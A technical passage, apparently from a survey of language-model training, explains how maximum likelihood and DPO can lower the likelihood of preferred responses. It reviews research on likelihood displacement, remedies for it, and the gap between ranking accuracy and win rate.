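There is a likelihood that does match expected quality. If quality is 0 or 1 and $G$ is the set of all good responses to a prompt, the definition of expected quality reduces to

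$$\mathbb{E}_Q[q] = \sum_{y \in G} Q(y) = Q(G),$$

the total probability of the good responses. Raising the likelihood of *the set* is the same thing as raising expected quality. A single good response only puts a floor under the total, and in the 200-token example training raised that floor from $10^{-44}$ to $10^{-35}$ or so.

The two kinds of likelihood are connected. When every demonstration is good, the probability of a demonstration is the probability that the model gives any good response, times the probability that it then picks this one. Taking logarithms and averaging over demonstrations gives

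$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}[\log Q(y)] \;=\; \log Q(G) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}[\log Q(y \mid G)].$$

Supervised fine-tuning maximises the left-hand side. The term $\log Q(G)$ is the logarithm of expected quality. The remaining term measures how well the model predicts *which* good response the demonstrator will choose, down to the wording and punctuation.

For long responses, most of a gain in log-likelihood can easily come from matching which good responses the demonstrators chose. A model that is right half the time has $\log Q(G) = -0.69$, so becoming right every time would gain it only 0.69 nats. If its log-likelihood on held-out demonstrations rises by 20 nats, at least 19.3 of them came from matching the demonstrators' choices more closely. The model may even have become less accurate, as in the earlier example with responses A, B and C, where A's share of the good responses tripled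 while their total probability fell from 0.6 to 0.4.

Joshi and colleagues argue that matching the demonstrator's choices usually has no value. For example, any complete solution to a Mathematical Olympiad problem earns full marks, and there are a vast number of such solutions. In their extreme case, there are infinitely many questions and every answer to each is right. A model then needs no data to be perfect, but no amount of data would let it match a particular demonstrator's habits. Matching can matter when a company wants its assistant to have one particular voice, because the wording is then part of the quality.

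Developers mostly maximise the likelihood of demonstrations because that is the data they have. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) notes that a mathematician's proof provides one correct answer but no information about which other answers are correct. Estimating $Q(G)$ requires sampling from the model and grading the results.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) trains models on tasks with checkable answers by maximising the average of $\log Q(G)$ over prompts, where $Q(G)$ is the probability that the model's response is good. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average of $Q(G)$ itself. The two objectives always agree on which model is better for a single prompt, but they differ across prompts because the logarithm gives more weight to prompts on which the model rarely succeeds. Going from 1% to 2% gains as much as going from 50% to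 100%. The paper also proves that the gradient of $\log Q(G)$ is the average gradient of the log-likelihood over the model's *own* successful responses. Raising the likelihood of good responses is therefore exactly the right way to increase $\log Q(G)$ if those responses are sampled from the current model.

### Covering the data or concentrating on good outputs

Maximum likelihood minimises the *forward* KL divergence, $D(P \,\|\, Q)$. Swapping the two distributions gives the *reverse* divergence, $D(Q \,\|\, P)$, which averages over the model's outputs instead of the data. Two opposite models illustrate how much this matters. For both, the ideal distribution consists of 100 equally likely responses, all good.

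| Model | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces noise 99% of the time and the ideal distribution 1% of the time | 4.6 nats | infinite | 0.01 |
| Always gives the same one of the 100 good responses | infinite | 4.6 nats | 1 |

The forward divergence is infinite if the model gives zero probability to anything in the data, so minimising it produces a model that covers everything in the data, a property Aboulalaâ calls mass-covering. The reverse divergence is infinite if the model produces anything that the ideal distribution never would, but it can stay finite when the model misses some responses. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, derives its exact value for a model that reproduces just one component of a mixture. The divergence is $-\ln$ of that component's weight, here $-\ln 0.01$, regardless of how many other components the model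 leaves out.

A model flexible enough to match the ideal distribution would bring both divergences to zero, so the choice between them matters when the model can't match it. Theis and colleagues fitted a single bell-shaped distribution to data that formed separate clusters. Maximum likelihood stretched it over all the clusters and the empty regions between them, whereas two other measures of distance produced a fit that covered one cluster well and missed the others.

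RLHF is on the reverse side. Substituting its best solution $\pi^*$ into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*),$$

so maximising the objective means minimising the reverse divergence from $\pi^*$. This suits a system that has to give one good answer. It depends on the reward being right, though, because $\pi^*$ is only as good as the reward model, and it can make responses less varied. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes reasoning models that settle on a single way of solving a problem after such training. Minimising the forward divergence would prevent this, but it requires samples from the target distribution, which nobody has.

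Covering the good responses is also valuable when something else will pick them out later. The mixture with 99% noise rarely gives a good response in one sample, but with 300 samples and a reliable grader it yields one 95% of the time. Chen, Huang and colleagues use this to defend likelihood as a training objective. They measure *coverage* by how often a response from the data is at least $N$ times less likely under the model than under the data distribution. They show that a low rate is necessary and sufficient for picking the best of about $N$ samples to work well, and prove that maximum likelihood achieves good coverage even when the divergence is too large to give a useful guarantee.

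In experiments on a graph reasoning task, the divergence grew in proportion to the length of the output, but coverage did not suffer. However, coverage sometimes got worse during training even as the divergence kept falling, so the checkpoint with the lowest divergence was not always the best one for repeated sampling. The case for raising likelihood is strongest for pretraining that will be followed by reinforcement learning or selection among samples. It is weaker when users will see the first sample.

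### Whether training leads to such models

The mixture shows only that a bad model can have good likelihoods. It doesn't show how much quality a real training run loses, and no developer has ever fine-tuned a chat model on good answers and got 99% noise. But maximum likelihood does push models towards milder versions of the same failure, and in some cases it selects the worse model outright.

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, propose that every language model is a mixture of this kind at the level of tokens. A model incurs a huge loss if it gives almost no probability to a token that then appears, and it has no way to determine exactly which tokens are impossible, so it gives every token a little probability. On this account, this produces the implausible tokens that spoil long samples. Spreading 1% of the probability this way at each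 step lowers the log-likelihood of a good 200-token response by only about 2 nats, but 87% of samples of that length will include at least one token drawn from that 1%.

Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as the true distribution plus near-uniform noise is an idealisation. Many stray tokens are also harmless. Cutting off low-probability tokens during sampling partly reduces the harm from the rest, though this step is not part of the likelihood objective.

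Maximum likelihood can also choose a bad model over a perfect one. Joshi and colleagues prove that this can happen even when every demonstration is correct and their number is unlimited. An example along the lines of their theorem has one question with 101 right answers and a demonstrator who always gives the same one. Training has to choose between two models:

- One spreads its probability evenly over the 101 right answers, so the demonstrated answer gets 1/101.
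- The other spreads it evenly over 100 answers, of which only the demonstrated one is right, so that answer gets 1/100.

In this example, maximum likelihood selects the model that is wrong 99% of the time. The example depends on restricting the choice of models, since a model that could copy the demonstrator would do so and always be right. But a model has no demonstrations to copy for prompts outside the training data, and Joshi and colleagues show that maximum likelihood can fail there even with a flexible model. They also describe a different learning rule that succeeds with the same demonstrations, so the data contain enough information to learn from.

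A more familiar failure is inventing facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that fitting a model to text leads to errors even if the text contains none. For example, if a person's birthday cannot be inferred from the training text, a model that always guesses a date at random gives the true date in a held-out text a log-likelihood of −5.9 nats. A model that answers "I don't know" 99% of the time and guesses otherwise gives it −10.5. The difference is 4.6 nats, as in the mixture argument, but here the model with the higher likelihood is almost always wrong.

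For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, this predicts a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model after pretraining to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which proved an earlier version of the result, found no such statistical reason for errors on facts that appear more than once or on systematic ones such as arithmetic. The proofs concern pretraining, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF and DPO reduce some kinds of false statement. Fine-tuning on demonstrations can also help if they use "I don't know" where the model doesn't know the answer, but their writers first have to find out what the model knows.

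## Why preference training can make the preferred response less likely

Supervised fine-tuning raises the likelihood of the responses it trains on, but preference training often doesn't. The DPO loss depends only on the margin, which is the preferred response's change in log-likelihood from the reference model minus the dispreferred response's change. Suppose training starts from the reference model and lowers the preferred response's log-likelihood from −50 to −55 nats and the dispreferred one's from −45 to −60. The margin rises from 0 to 10, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.31, although the preferred response is now about 150 times less likely.

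Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, define likelihood displacement as a case where training lowers the loss but leaves preferred responses with a lower average log-likelihood than they started with. *ACPO* (2026), a paper on models that handle both images and text, applies the term to a result that doesn't meet this definition. It tracks the reward implied by DPO, which is $\beta$ times a response's log-ratio to the reference model. For preferred responses, this reward rose at first and then fell to about +2, while for dispreferred ones it fell to −25. A positive value means that the preferred responses were still more likely than before training.

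Displacement also affects responses outside the training set. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compared likelihoods before and after preference training and found the same fall on test data.

### How one step can lower both likelihoods

Let $g_+$ be the gradient of the preferred response's log-likelihood, meaning the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises it fastest, and let $g_-$ be the same for the dispreferred response. (These are vectors, unlike the log-ratio $g(y)$ used earlier.) One gradient step on the DPO loss for a single comparison moves the parameters by

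$$C\,(g_+ - g_-), \qquad C = \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $m$ the current margin. For a small step, the change in a log-likelihood is the inner product of its gradient with this movement:

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) \approx C\big(\|g_+\|^2 - g_+ \cdot g_-\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l \mid x) \approx C\big(g_+ \cdot g_- - \|g_-\|^2\big).$$

So the preferred response becomes less likely when

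$$g_+ \cdot g_- > \|g_+\|^2.$$

Subtracting the second change from the first gives the change in the margin, $C\,\|g_+ - g_-\|^2$, which cannot be negative. To first order, then, the margin never shrinks, whatever happens to the two likelihoods. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derive these conditions and distinguish three outcomes. With made-up gradients, and changes in units of $C$, they look like this:

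| Length of $g_+$ | Length of $g_-$ | Inner product | Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.4 | +0.6 | −3.6 | +4.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.6 | −0.6 | −2.4 | +1.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.6 | +2.4 | +0.6 | +1.8 |

The first row shows what developers want. In the second, both responses become less likely. In the third, both become more likely, which is a problem if the dispreferred response is unsafe. Yuan and colleagues observed the second and third outcomes when training on a dataset of Reddit summaries.

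The inner product of two gradients is never larger than the product of their lengths, so the preferred response can become less likely only if the dispreferred response has the longer gradient and the two gradients point in similar directions. Yuan and colleagues report that the dispreferred response often does have the longer gradient. This may be partly because improbable tokens have large gradients. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is one minus its probability, so it is 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01 and only 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9.

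Similar directions are also common. In a simplified setting, Yuan and colleagues prove that the inner product grows as two responses share more tokens. *DPO-Shift* points out that the way developers build preference data tends to produce such pairs. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, contains answers by different language models to the same prompt, and GPT-4 judges which is better. Two competent answers to the same question tend to resemble each other.

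### The squeezing effect

Probabilities sum to one, so if both responses lose likelihood, others must gain. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked out which ones for the simplest case, where training pushes down one token at one position. The model's scores for the tokens are called logits, and a token's probability is proportional to $e^{z}$, where $z$ is its logit. A push of strength $s$ against token $y$ changes the logits as follows:

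$$z_y \to z_y - s\,(1 - p_y), \qquad z_i \to z_i + s\,p_i \ \text{ for every other token } i.$$

Every other logit rises in proportion to that token's current probability, so the likeliest token gets the biggest boost. With four tokens and $s = 1$:

| Token | Before | Logit change when pushing down D | After pushing down D | After pushing down A instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | +0.60 | 70.8% | 45.4% |
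| B | 25% | +0.25 | 20.8% | 36.2% |
| C | 10% | +0.10 | 7.2% | 12.5% |
| D | 5% | −0.95 | 1.3% | 5.9% |

Pushing down D, the least likely token, frees less than 4 percentage points of probability. A gains almost 11, mostly from B and C, whose logits rose by less than A's. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that the pushed-down token always loses probability and that the most likely of the other tokens always gains it. More of the remaining tokens lose probability when the distribution is more peaked and the pushed-down token is less likely.

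Pushing down A, the most likely token, has a much better result, because B, C and D all become more likely. This is one reason on-policy data may work better. Responses sampled from the current model consist mostly of tokens to which it assigns high probability, whereas dispreferred responses from other sources often contain unlikely ones.

DPO also pushes the preferred response up, which can cancel the squeeze. If B is the preferred token at the same position and is pushed up as strongly as D is pushed down, the changes add up to +1 for B, −1 for D and nothing for A and C. B then rises from 25% to 49%. But once the two responses diverge, the model predicts their next tokens from different preceding text, so the two pushes no longer act on the same probabilities. Ren and Sutherland expect squeezing to dominate when the preceding texts are dissimilar, but they leave the interaction between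 the pushes to future work.

Ren and Sutherland trained small models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 comparisons and tracked the likelihood of many kinds of response, including rephrasings of the preferred and dispreferred ones. All of these eventually became less likely during DPO. To find out what became more likely, they added up the log-probability of the model's top-rated token at each position in the preferred responses. Over eight epochs (passes over the data), this sum rose from −113 to −63 nats. The top tokens need not form a sentence, because the model predicted each one from the preceding preferred text, not from its own earlier choices. The increase is good evidence that the model's predictions became more peaked, but it doesn't identify a response that users would start to see.

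*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) describes the same effect in vision-language models and attributes it to "easy negatives", dispreferred responses that the model already considers unlikely. DPO gives less weight to comparisons with a large margin, but the paper argues that this reduction is often too small to control the downward push.

### How training for "No" can produce "Yes"

Squeezing at a shared position cancels out, so it can't explain displacement when each response is a single token. Razin and colleagues found displacement there too. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, fine-tuned each model to give the preferred answer, and then ran DPO on just one prompt with one pair of tokens. The table lists some of the largest falls during training, averaged over ten choices of prompt:

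| Model | Preference | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", "No" with a leading space |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", "sure" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes", "Yes" with a leading space |

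Razin and colleagues call displacement *benign* if the responses that become more likely are as good as the preferred one, and *catastrophic* if they are much worse. The last row of the table has the largest fall but is benign, because the model mostly switched to other spellings of the same word. In the other three rows, tokens with a different or opposite meaning became more likely. The size of a fall is therefore a poor guide to how harmful it is.

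A model computes each token's logit as the inner product of the *hidden embedding*, a vector that summarises the text so far, and the token's *unembedding*, a vector specific to that token. Training the model to prefer one token over another moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the dispreferred token's. This raises the logit of any token whose unembedding points in that direction.

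Suppose each unembedding is a single number that measures how negative the answer is, with −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". Preferring "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding by 1 − 2 = −1, towards less negative answers. The logits change by +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never":

| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "No" (preferred) | 85% | 53% |
| "Never" (dispreferred) | 5% | 1% |
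| "Yes" | 10% | 46% |

"No" has become more likely relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has become more likely relative to both. The gradient condition predicts the fall in the probability of "No". Each token's gradient here is its number minus the probability-weighted average of all three, which is 0.85. That makes $g_+ = 0.15$ and $g_- = 1.15$, and their product, 0.17, exceeds $g_+^2 = 0.02$. Real unembeddings have thousands of dimensions and change during training, but Razin and colleagues derive the same dependence on the unembeddings' directions.

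For longer responses, the hidden embeddings matter as well. Let $H_+$ be the sum of the model's hidden embeddings over all positions of the preferred response, and $H_-$ the same for the dispreferred one. Razin and colleagues define the *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score as

$$\text{CHES} = H_+ \cdot H_- - \|H_+\|^2.$$

This score has the same form as the gradient condition, but uses embeddings in place of gradients, and computing it requires only one pass of the model over the data. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's likelihood.

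To test whether CHES predicts displacement, researchers ranked the comparisons in a dataset by CHES and trained a separate model on each of five groups of 512, taken from different points in the ranking. On UltraFeedback, the order of the groups by CHES matched their order by displacement. Training on low-scoring groups made preferred responses more likely, and training on high-scoring groups made them much less likely. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the similarity of their final hidden embeddings, did not predict displacement.

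CHES depends partly on response length. Hidden embeddings in current models nearly always have positive inner products, so a long dispreferred response raises the score. For filtering data, Razin and colleagues use a version that divides by the response lengths.

### When a fall does harm

Even perfect training can make a preferred response less likely. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contains one comparison between the first two:

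| Response | Reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 1 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Dispreferred | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Not in the data | 2 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

The right-hand column is the exact solution to the RLHF objective with $\beta = 1$. The preferred response loses probability because an even better one exists, and expected reward rises from 0.90 to 1.38. If the third response instead had a reward of −2 and the probabilities stayed the same, expected reward would fall from 0.10 to −0.51. The DPO loss is the same in both cases because it does not depend on the third response.

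A fall in a response's likelihood can also correct an earlier overestimate. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a DPO step makes a response more likely if its true chance of winning a comparison is higher than the chance implied by the model, and less likely if the true chance is lower. For example, a response that wins 60% of its comparisons should become less likely if the model implies 80%.

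Preference training does harm when it lowers the total probability of good responses, which researchers can check only by sampling from the model. Lowering the probability of one particular long response does no direct harm, because users almost never see that exact response.

Razin and colleagues did this in an experiment on safety training. They took two models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more:

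1. For each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals, the model wrote two responses.
2. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. If both had the same label, a separate reward model picked the winner.
3. DPO trained the model on these comparisons.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The only goal of training was to increase refusals, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop.

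Before training, the models already refused so often that both responses were refusals for over 70% of prompts. Most comparisons therefore taught the model to prefer one refusal over another, much like "No" over "Never". Picking the winner of such pairs at random led to similar results, so the reward model's preferences were not the cause. Using the model's own responses did not help either, although the model generated them before training and DPO did not refresh them as the model changed.

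This is strong evidence that ignoring absolute likelihood can be dangerous, but the data were narrow and most pairs were nearly identical, which made displacement unusually likely. Razin and colleagues note that developers have used DPO successfully to improve general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is often harmless there.

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, offer an explanation for these successes. They measured how DPO changed the log-probability of each token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's training responses. Most tokens changed by less than 2.5 nats either way, but the token that fell most in a response typically lost around 10 nats. A drop that large on one token makes the whole response about 22,000 times less likely, even if the probabilities of the other tokens barely change. The model can presumably often use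 another word instead. But if the token opens a refusal, avoiding it may lead to a very different response, so a fall concentrated on a few tokens isn't always harmless.

### Holding up the preferred likelihood

The most direct remedy is to add a likelihood term, $-\lambda \log \pi(y_w \mid x)$, to the DPO loss. This adds $\eta\lambda\, g_+$ to each update, which raises the preferred log-likelihood by $\eta\lambda\,\|g_+\|^2$. In the second row of the table of gradients, where the preferred log-likelihood fell by $0.6\,C$, the added term prevents the drop if $\eta\lambda$ is at least $0.6\,C$. At the start of training with $\beta = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.03$ is enough. The DPO gradient weakens as the margin grows, but the likelihood term has a fixed weight, so the model increasingly learns to imitate the preferred responses, including any that are merely the better of two poor ones.

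DPO-Positive, which Yuan and colleagues describe as an earlier fix, adds a penalty to DPO only when the preferred response is less likely than under the reference model. Otherwise, it is identical to DPO.

Im and colleagues' method, N-DPO, instead penalises changes in the combined probability of the two responses. If the two start at 0.3 and 0.4 and their total stays at 0.7, the preferred response can gain only what the other loses, and all other responses keep their combined 0.3. For real text, the method uses length-normalised probabilities, so this holds only approximately. Its corrections mainly affect improbable tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it greatly reduced the extreme drops in token probability but left the typical token's change about the same.

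They compared these remedies on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers against GPT-4's. The figures are win rates in per cent, adjusted for length because judges tend to favour longer answers:

| Training | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 18.8 | 4.5 |
| DPO | 23.7 | 21.7 | 9.0 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 20.1 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
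| DPO-Positive | 18.2 | 15.9 | 4.4 |
| N-DPO | 25.5 | 25.0 | 9.9 |

Both methods that directly keep up the likelihood of the preferred response did worse than plain DPO on all three models. The drop to 4.1% is so large that something specific to that run, such as a poor setting, may have contributed. But on seven benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, DPO-Positive raised every model's average score by about one point, while DPO lowered it by two to three. N-DPO also adds length normalisation to DPO, but Im and colleagues report that it worked better with the penalty than with length normalisation alone.

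### Removing or preparing the difficult pairs

Developers can drop the comparisons that cause displacement instead of changing the loss. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of comparisons with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. Refusal rates then rose instead of falling. Adding a likelihood term to the loss also prevented the drop, but it raised refusal rates less. Keeping up to 15% of the comparisons worked about as well as keeping 5%, but when more were kept, refusal rates fell again.

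Discarding at least 85% of the data is a major drawback of CHES filtering. The filter also tended to remove pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers, so some of the benefit may come from keeping pairs in which one response refuses and the other complies. Razin and colleagues did not test whether the filter helps with general instruction-following.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried a cruder filter than CHES in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*. They removed pairs of responses whose log-likelihoods under the reference model differed by at most 3 nats. This barely changed the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which went from 24.1% to 23.9% for Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 32.6% to 32.9% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The filter may miss the pairs that CHES identifies, because two responses can be equally likely and still have little in common.

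*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs. Its method, MixDPO, keeps them and organises training by difficulty. With Llama-3-8B and UltraFeedback, it outperformed DPO-Positive and DPO with a likelihood term.

Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to fine-tune the model on the dispreferred responses as well as the preferred ones before DPO. This makes the dispreferred responses likely, so that DPO pushes down probable tokens, like A in the example, rather than already improbable ones, like D. They tested this on Qwen1.5-1.8B with two language models as judges. Before DPO, the model with the extra fine-tuning won 47% of comparisons against the ordinary one, which makes sense because it had learned from worse examples. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% according to one judge and 60% according to the other.

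### Changing the penalty or the update

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause in DPO's mathematics. RLHF penalises drift from the reference model over all possible responses, but the DPO loss contains only the responses in the data. The paper proves that the DPO loss also follows from a weaker objective that penalises drift only for the responses in the data.

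The penalty for a response is a function $f(t)$, where $t$ is the response's probability divided by its reference probability. For the KL divergence, $f(t) = t \log t$, which is lowest at $t = 1/e \approx 0.37$. Under the weaker objective, if some response outside the data has a reward at least as high as those inside it, the best solution cuts every response in the data to $1/e$ (about 37%) of its reference probability or less. This includes the preferred responses, whose log-probability falls by at least one nat.

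A penalty can counteract displacement only if its lowest point is at $t = 1$ or above. Pipano and colleagues choose one that meets this condition, $f(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$. It isn't convex (its curve doesn't bend upwards everywhere), but they prove that a convenient loss like DPO's doesn't require convexity. Their method, SquaredPO, amounts to DPO with each response's $\beta$ divided by its $t$. If a preferred response falls to half its reference probability, its $\beta$ doubles, and the loss penalises further falls more heavily.

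They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those it wrote before training:

| Win rate against the original model | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 epoch | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| After 2 epochs | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| After 4 epochs | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Under DPO, 99.6% of the preferred responses that lost likelihood in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. Preferred responses still became less likely on average under SquaredPO, though by much less than under DPO. The condition on $f$ is necessary but has not been proven sufficient. SquaredPO avoided the damage from long training, but it barely improved on the original model, with a win rate of 51%. The settings were not tuned for SquaredPO, which may have worsened its results.

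Chen and colleagues' method, ComPO, first runs DPO on the pairs that pass its filter, then trains on the remaining, difficult pairs without a loss function. For these, it makes well over a thousand small random changes to the model's output layer and checks whether each one makes the preferred responses more likely *and* the dispreferred ones less likely, on average over a batch. It then makes a single update that moves towards the changes that passed and away from those that failed. A change that lowers both likelihoods fails, no matter how much it widens the margin between them.

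Adding this stage raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 23.9% to 26.2% for Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 32.9% to 35.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder prompts, Mistral-7B-Instruct fell from 14.2% to 10.5%. Chen and colleagues also report how log-likelihoods changed within individual pairs. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, at the larger of two step sizes, the preferred response gained between 0.01 and 0.03 nats and the dispreferred one lost about 0.11. Such small gains in the likelihood of preferred responses are unlikely to explain the higher win rate.

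## Likelihood scores compared with win rates

Developers who train a model on comparisons can track its progress with several scores. Most take little compute, because the model only has to score responses that already exist. Of the common scores, only the win rate is based on new responses, which are what users see.

| Score | What it measures | Responses it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred likelihood | How likely the model finds the preferred responses | Fixed dataset |
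| Margin | How much more likelihood the preferred response has gained since training began than the dispreferred one | Fixed dataset |
| DPO reward accuracy | Share of comparisons with a positive margin | Fixed dataset |
| Ranking accuracy | Share of comparisons in which the preferred response is the more likely one | Fixed dataset |
| Win rate | How often a judge prefers the model's response to a competitor's | The model's own samples |

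Only the win rate is on-policy by definition. Researchers could compute the other four measures on fresh samples, but they usually don't. The gap between these measures and the win rate can be large in principle. Chen and colleagues point out that a strong classifier trained on the comparisons would maximise ranking accuracy but might still write poor text.

### Why ranking accuracy stays low

Chen and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of open models already trained with RLHF or DPO, such as Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO. Most scored below 60% on common preference datasets, where guessing would score 50%. On the AlpacaFarm validation set, four of these models scored 40% to 42%, or 53% to 54% with length-normalised likelihoods.

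Perfect training would do much better. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the share of raters who prefer one response determines the difference in reward, so the known solution to the RLHF objective gives the likelihood ratio directly. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefer $y_w$, then

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

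With $\beta = 0.1$ and three out of four raters in favour, the last term is 11 nats, so perfect training would correct the ranking unless the reference model's log-likelihood for the worse response was more than 11 nats higher than for the better one. If only 60% of raters agree, the term is 4 nats. For three of the four models, the formula gives an idealised ranking accuracy of 97% to 99% at the median setting of $\beta$. Treating unanimous pairs as near-certain preferences may exaggerate what perfect training could achieve, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

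Chen and colleagues trace much of the gap to the reference model. If it favours the dispreferred response by $c$ nats, DPO has corrected the ranking only once the loss on that comparison falls to $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. With $\beta = 0.1$:

| Reference model's lead for the worse response | Loss needed to correct the ranking |
|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0.69 (the starting value) |
| 10 nats | 0.31 |
| 30 nats | 0.049 |
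| 50 nats | 0.007 |

Margins of tens of nats arise easily when responses are hundreds of tokens long. Training also slows as the margin grows, because DPO gives a comparison less than a tenth of its initial weight once its margin reaches 30 nats.

In practice, training ends long before most rankings change. Chen and colleagues trained three models on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless responses. When Pythia 2.8B, a small research model, reached its lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the comparisons the model ranked wrongly. DPO had mostly widened the margin on comparisons the model already ranked correctly.

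Even perfect training can leave a better response less likely than a worse one, so a low ranking accuracy doesn't mean that a model is bad. Chen and colleagues use the score to study what preference training does, and do not recommend it as a measure of quality.

### Win rate can fall while ranking accuracy rises

Chen and colleagues followed Pythia 2.8B through one epoch of DPO to connect the two scores. At each checkpoint, GPT-4 judged the model's responses to 500 training prompts. Win rate and ranking accuracy rose together early in training. As the model's parameters moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy continued to rise but win rate fell. The loss on held-out comparisons was still falling then, so a developer who stopped at the lowest loss would have trained for too long.

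They then varied how strongly the DPO loss depends on the reference model and trained a new model for each setting. Win rate and ranking accuracy again agreed for models that stayed close to the reference model and diverged for those that moved far away. They speculate that widening the margin too far damages abilities the model acquired in pretraining. Both experiments used one small model and one dataset, but they show that win rate and ranking accuracy can move in opposite directions within a single training run.

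The same split appears between methods. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared offline training, which uses a fixed set of comparisons, with online training, which uses responses sampled from the model as it changes. They trained a preference model with 11 billion parameters, treated its judgements as correct, and used it to relabel four public datasets and determine win rates. Offline runs learned directly from the new labels. Online runs used the labels to train a smaller preference model, then used that model to judge new samples. Both used identity preference optimisation (IPO), a loss related to DPO that pushes the margin towards a fixed target.

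Tang and colleagues found that online training reached a higher peak win rate than offline training on all four tasks. But when they used the trained models to classify the comparisons in the dataset, offline models got 60% to 70% right and online models slightly less than half. They measured accuracy relative to the reference model, so it corresponds to DPO reward accuracy, not ranking accuracy. Among offline runs, accuracy correlated little with win rate. The preferred responses in the dataset became less likely in every run, and most of all in the offline ones.

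Tang and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the gap in win rate:

- *Coverage.* They gave offline training all the responses that an online run had generated, in shuffled order. This hardly helped, except on one of the four tasks.
- *Quality.* They built an offline dataset from the responses of the best online models. Models trained on it improved only slightly on the starting model.
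- *Size.* Policies with up to 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap but did not close it.

They also replaced IPO with a loss that only raises the likelihood of the better of two responses. Online training still did better on two of three tasks. But with this loss, offline training on the shuffled online data did about as well as online training. So when training only raises likelihoods, the choice of responses may matter more than the order in which the model sees them.

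A perfectly trained model should assign higher likelihoods to its better responses than to its worse ones. Another test checked this on the models' own samples. None of the models, online or offline, ranked their responses significantly better than chance, even though the online models had learned to write better ones.

### The best likelihood was in the middle

Shi and colleagues trained two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback and on a private dataset of over 100,000 comparisons. They tried six settings each of DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, which becomes zero once the preferred response leads by a set amount. During training they recorded the average log-likelihood per token of preferred responses in held-out data.

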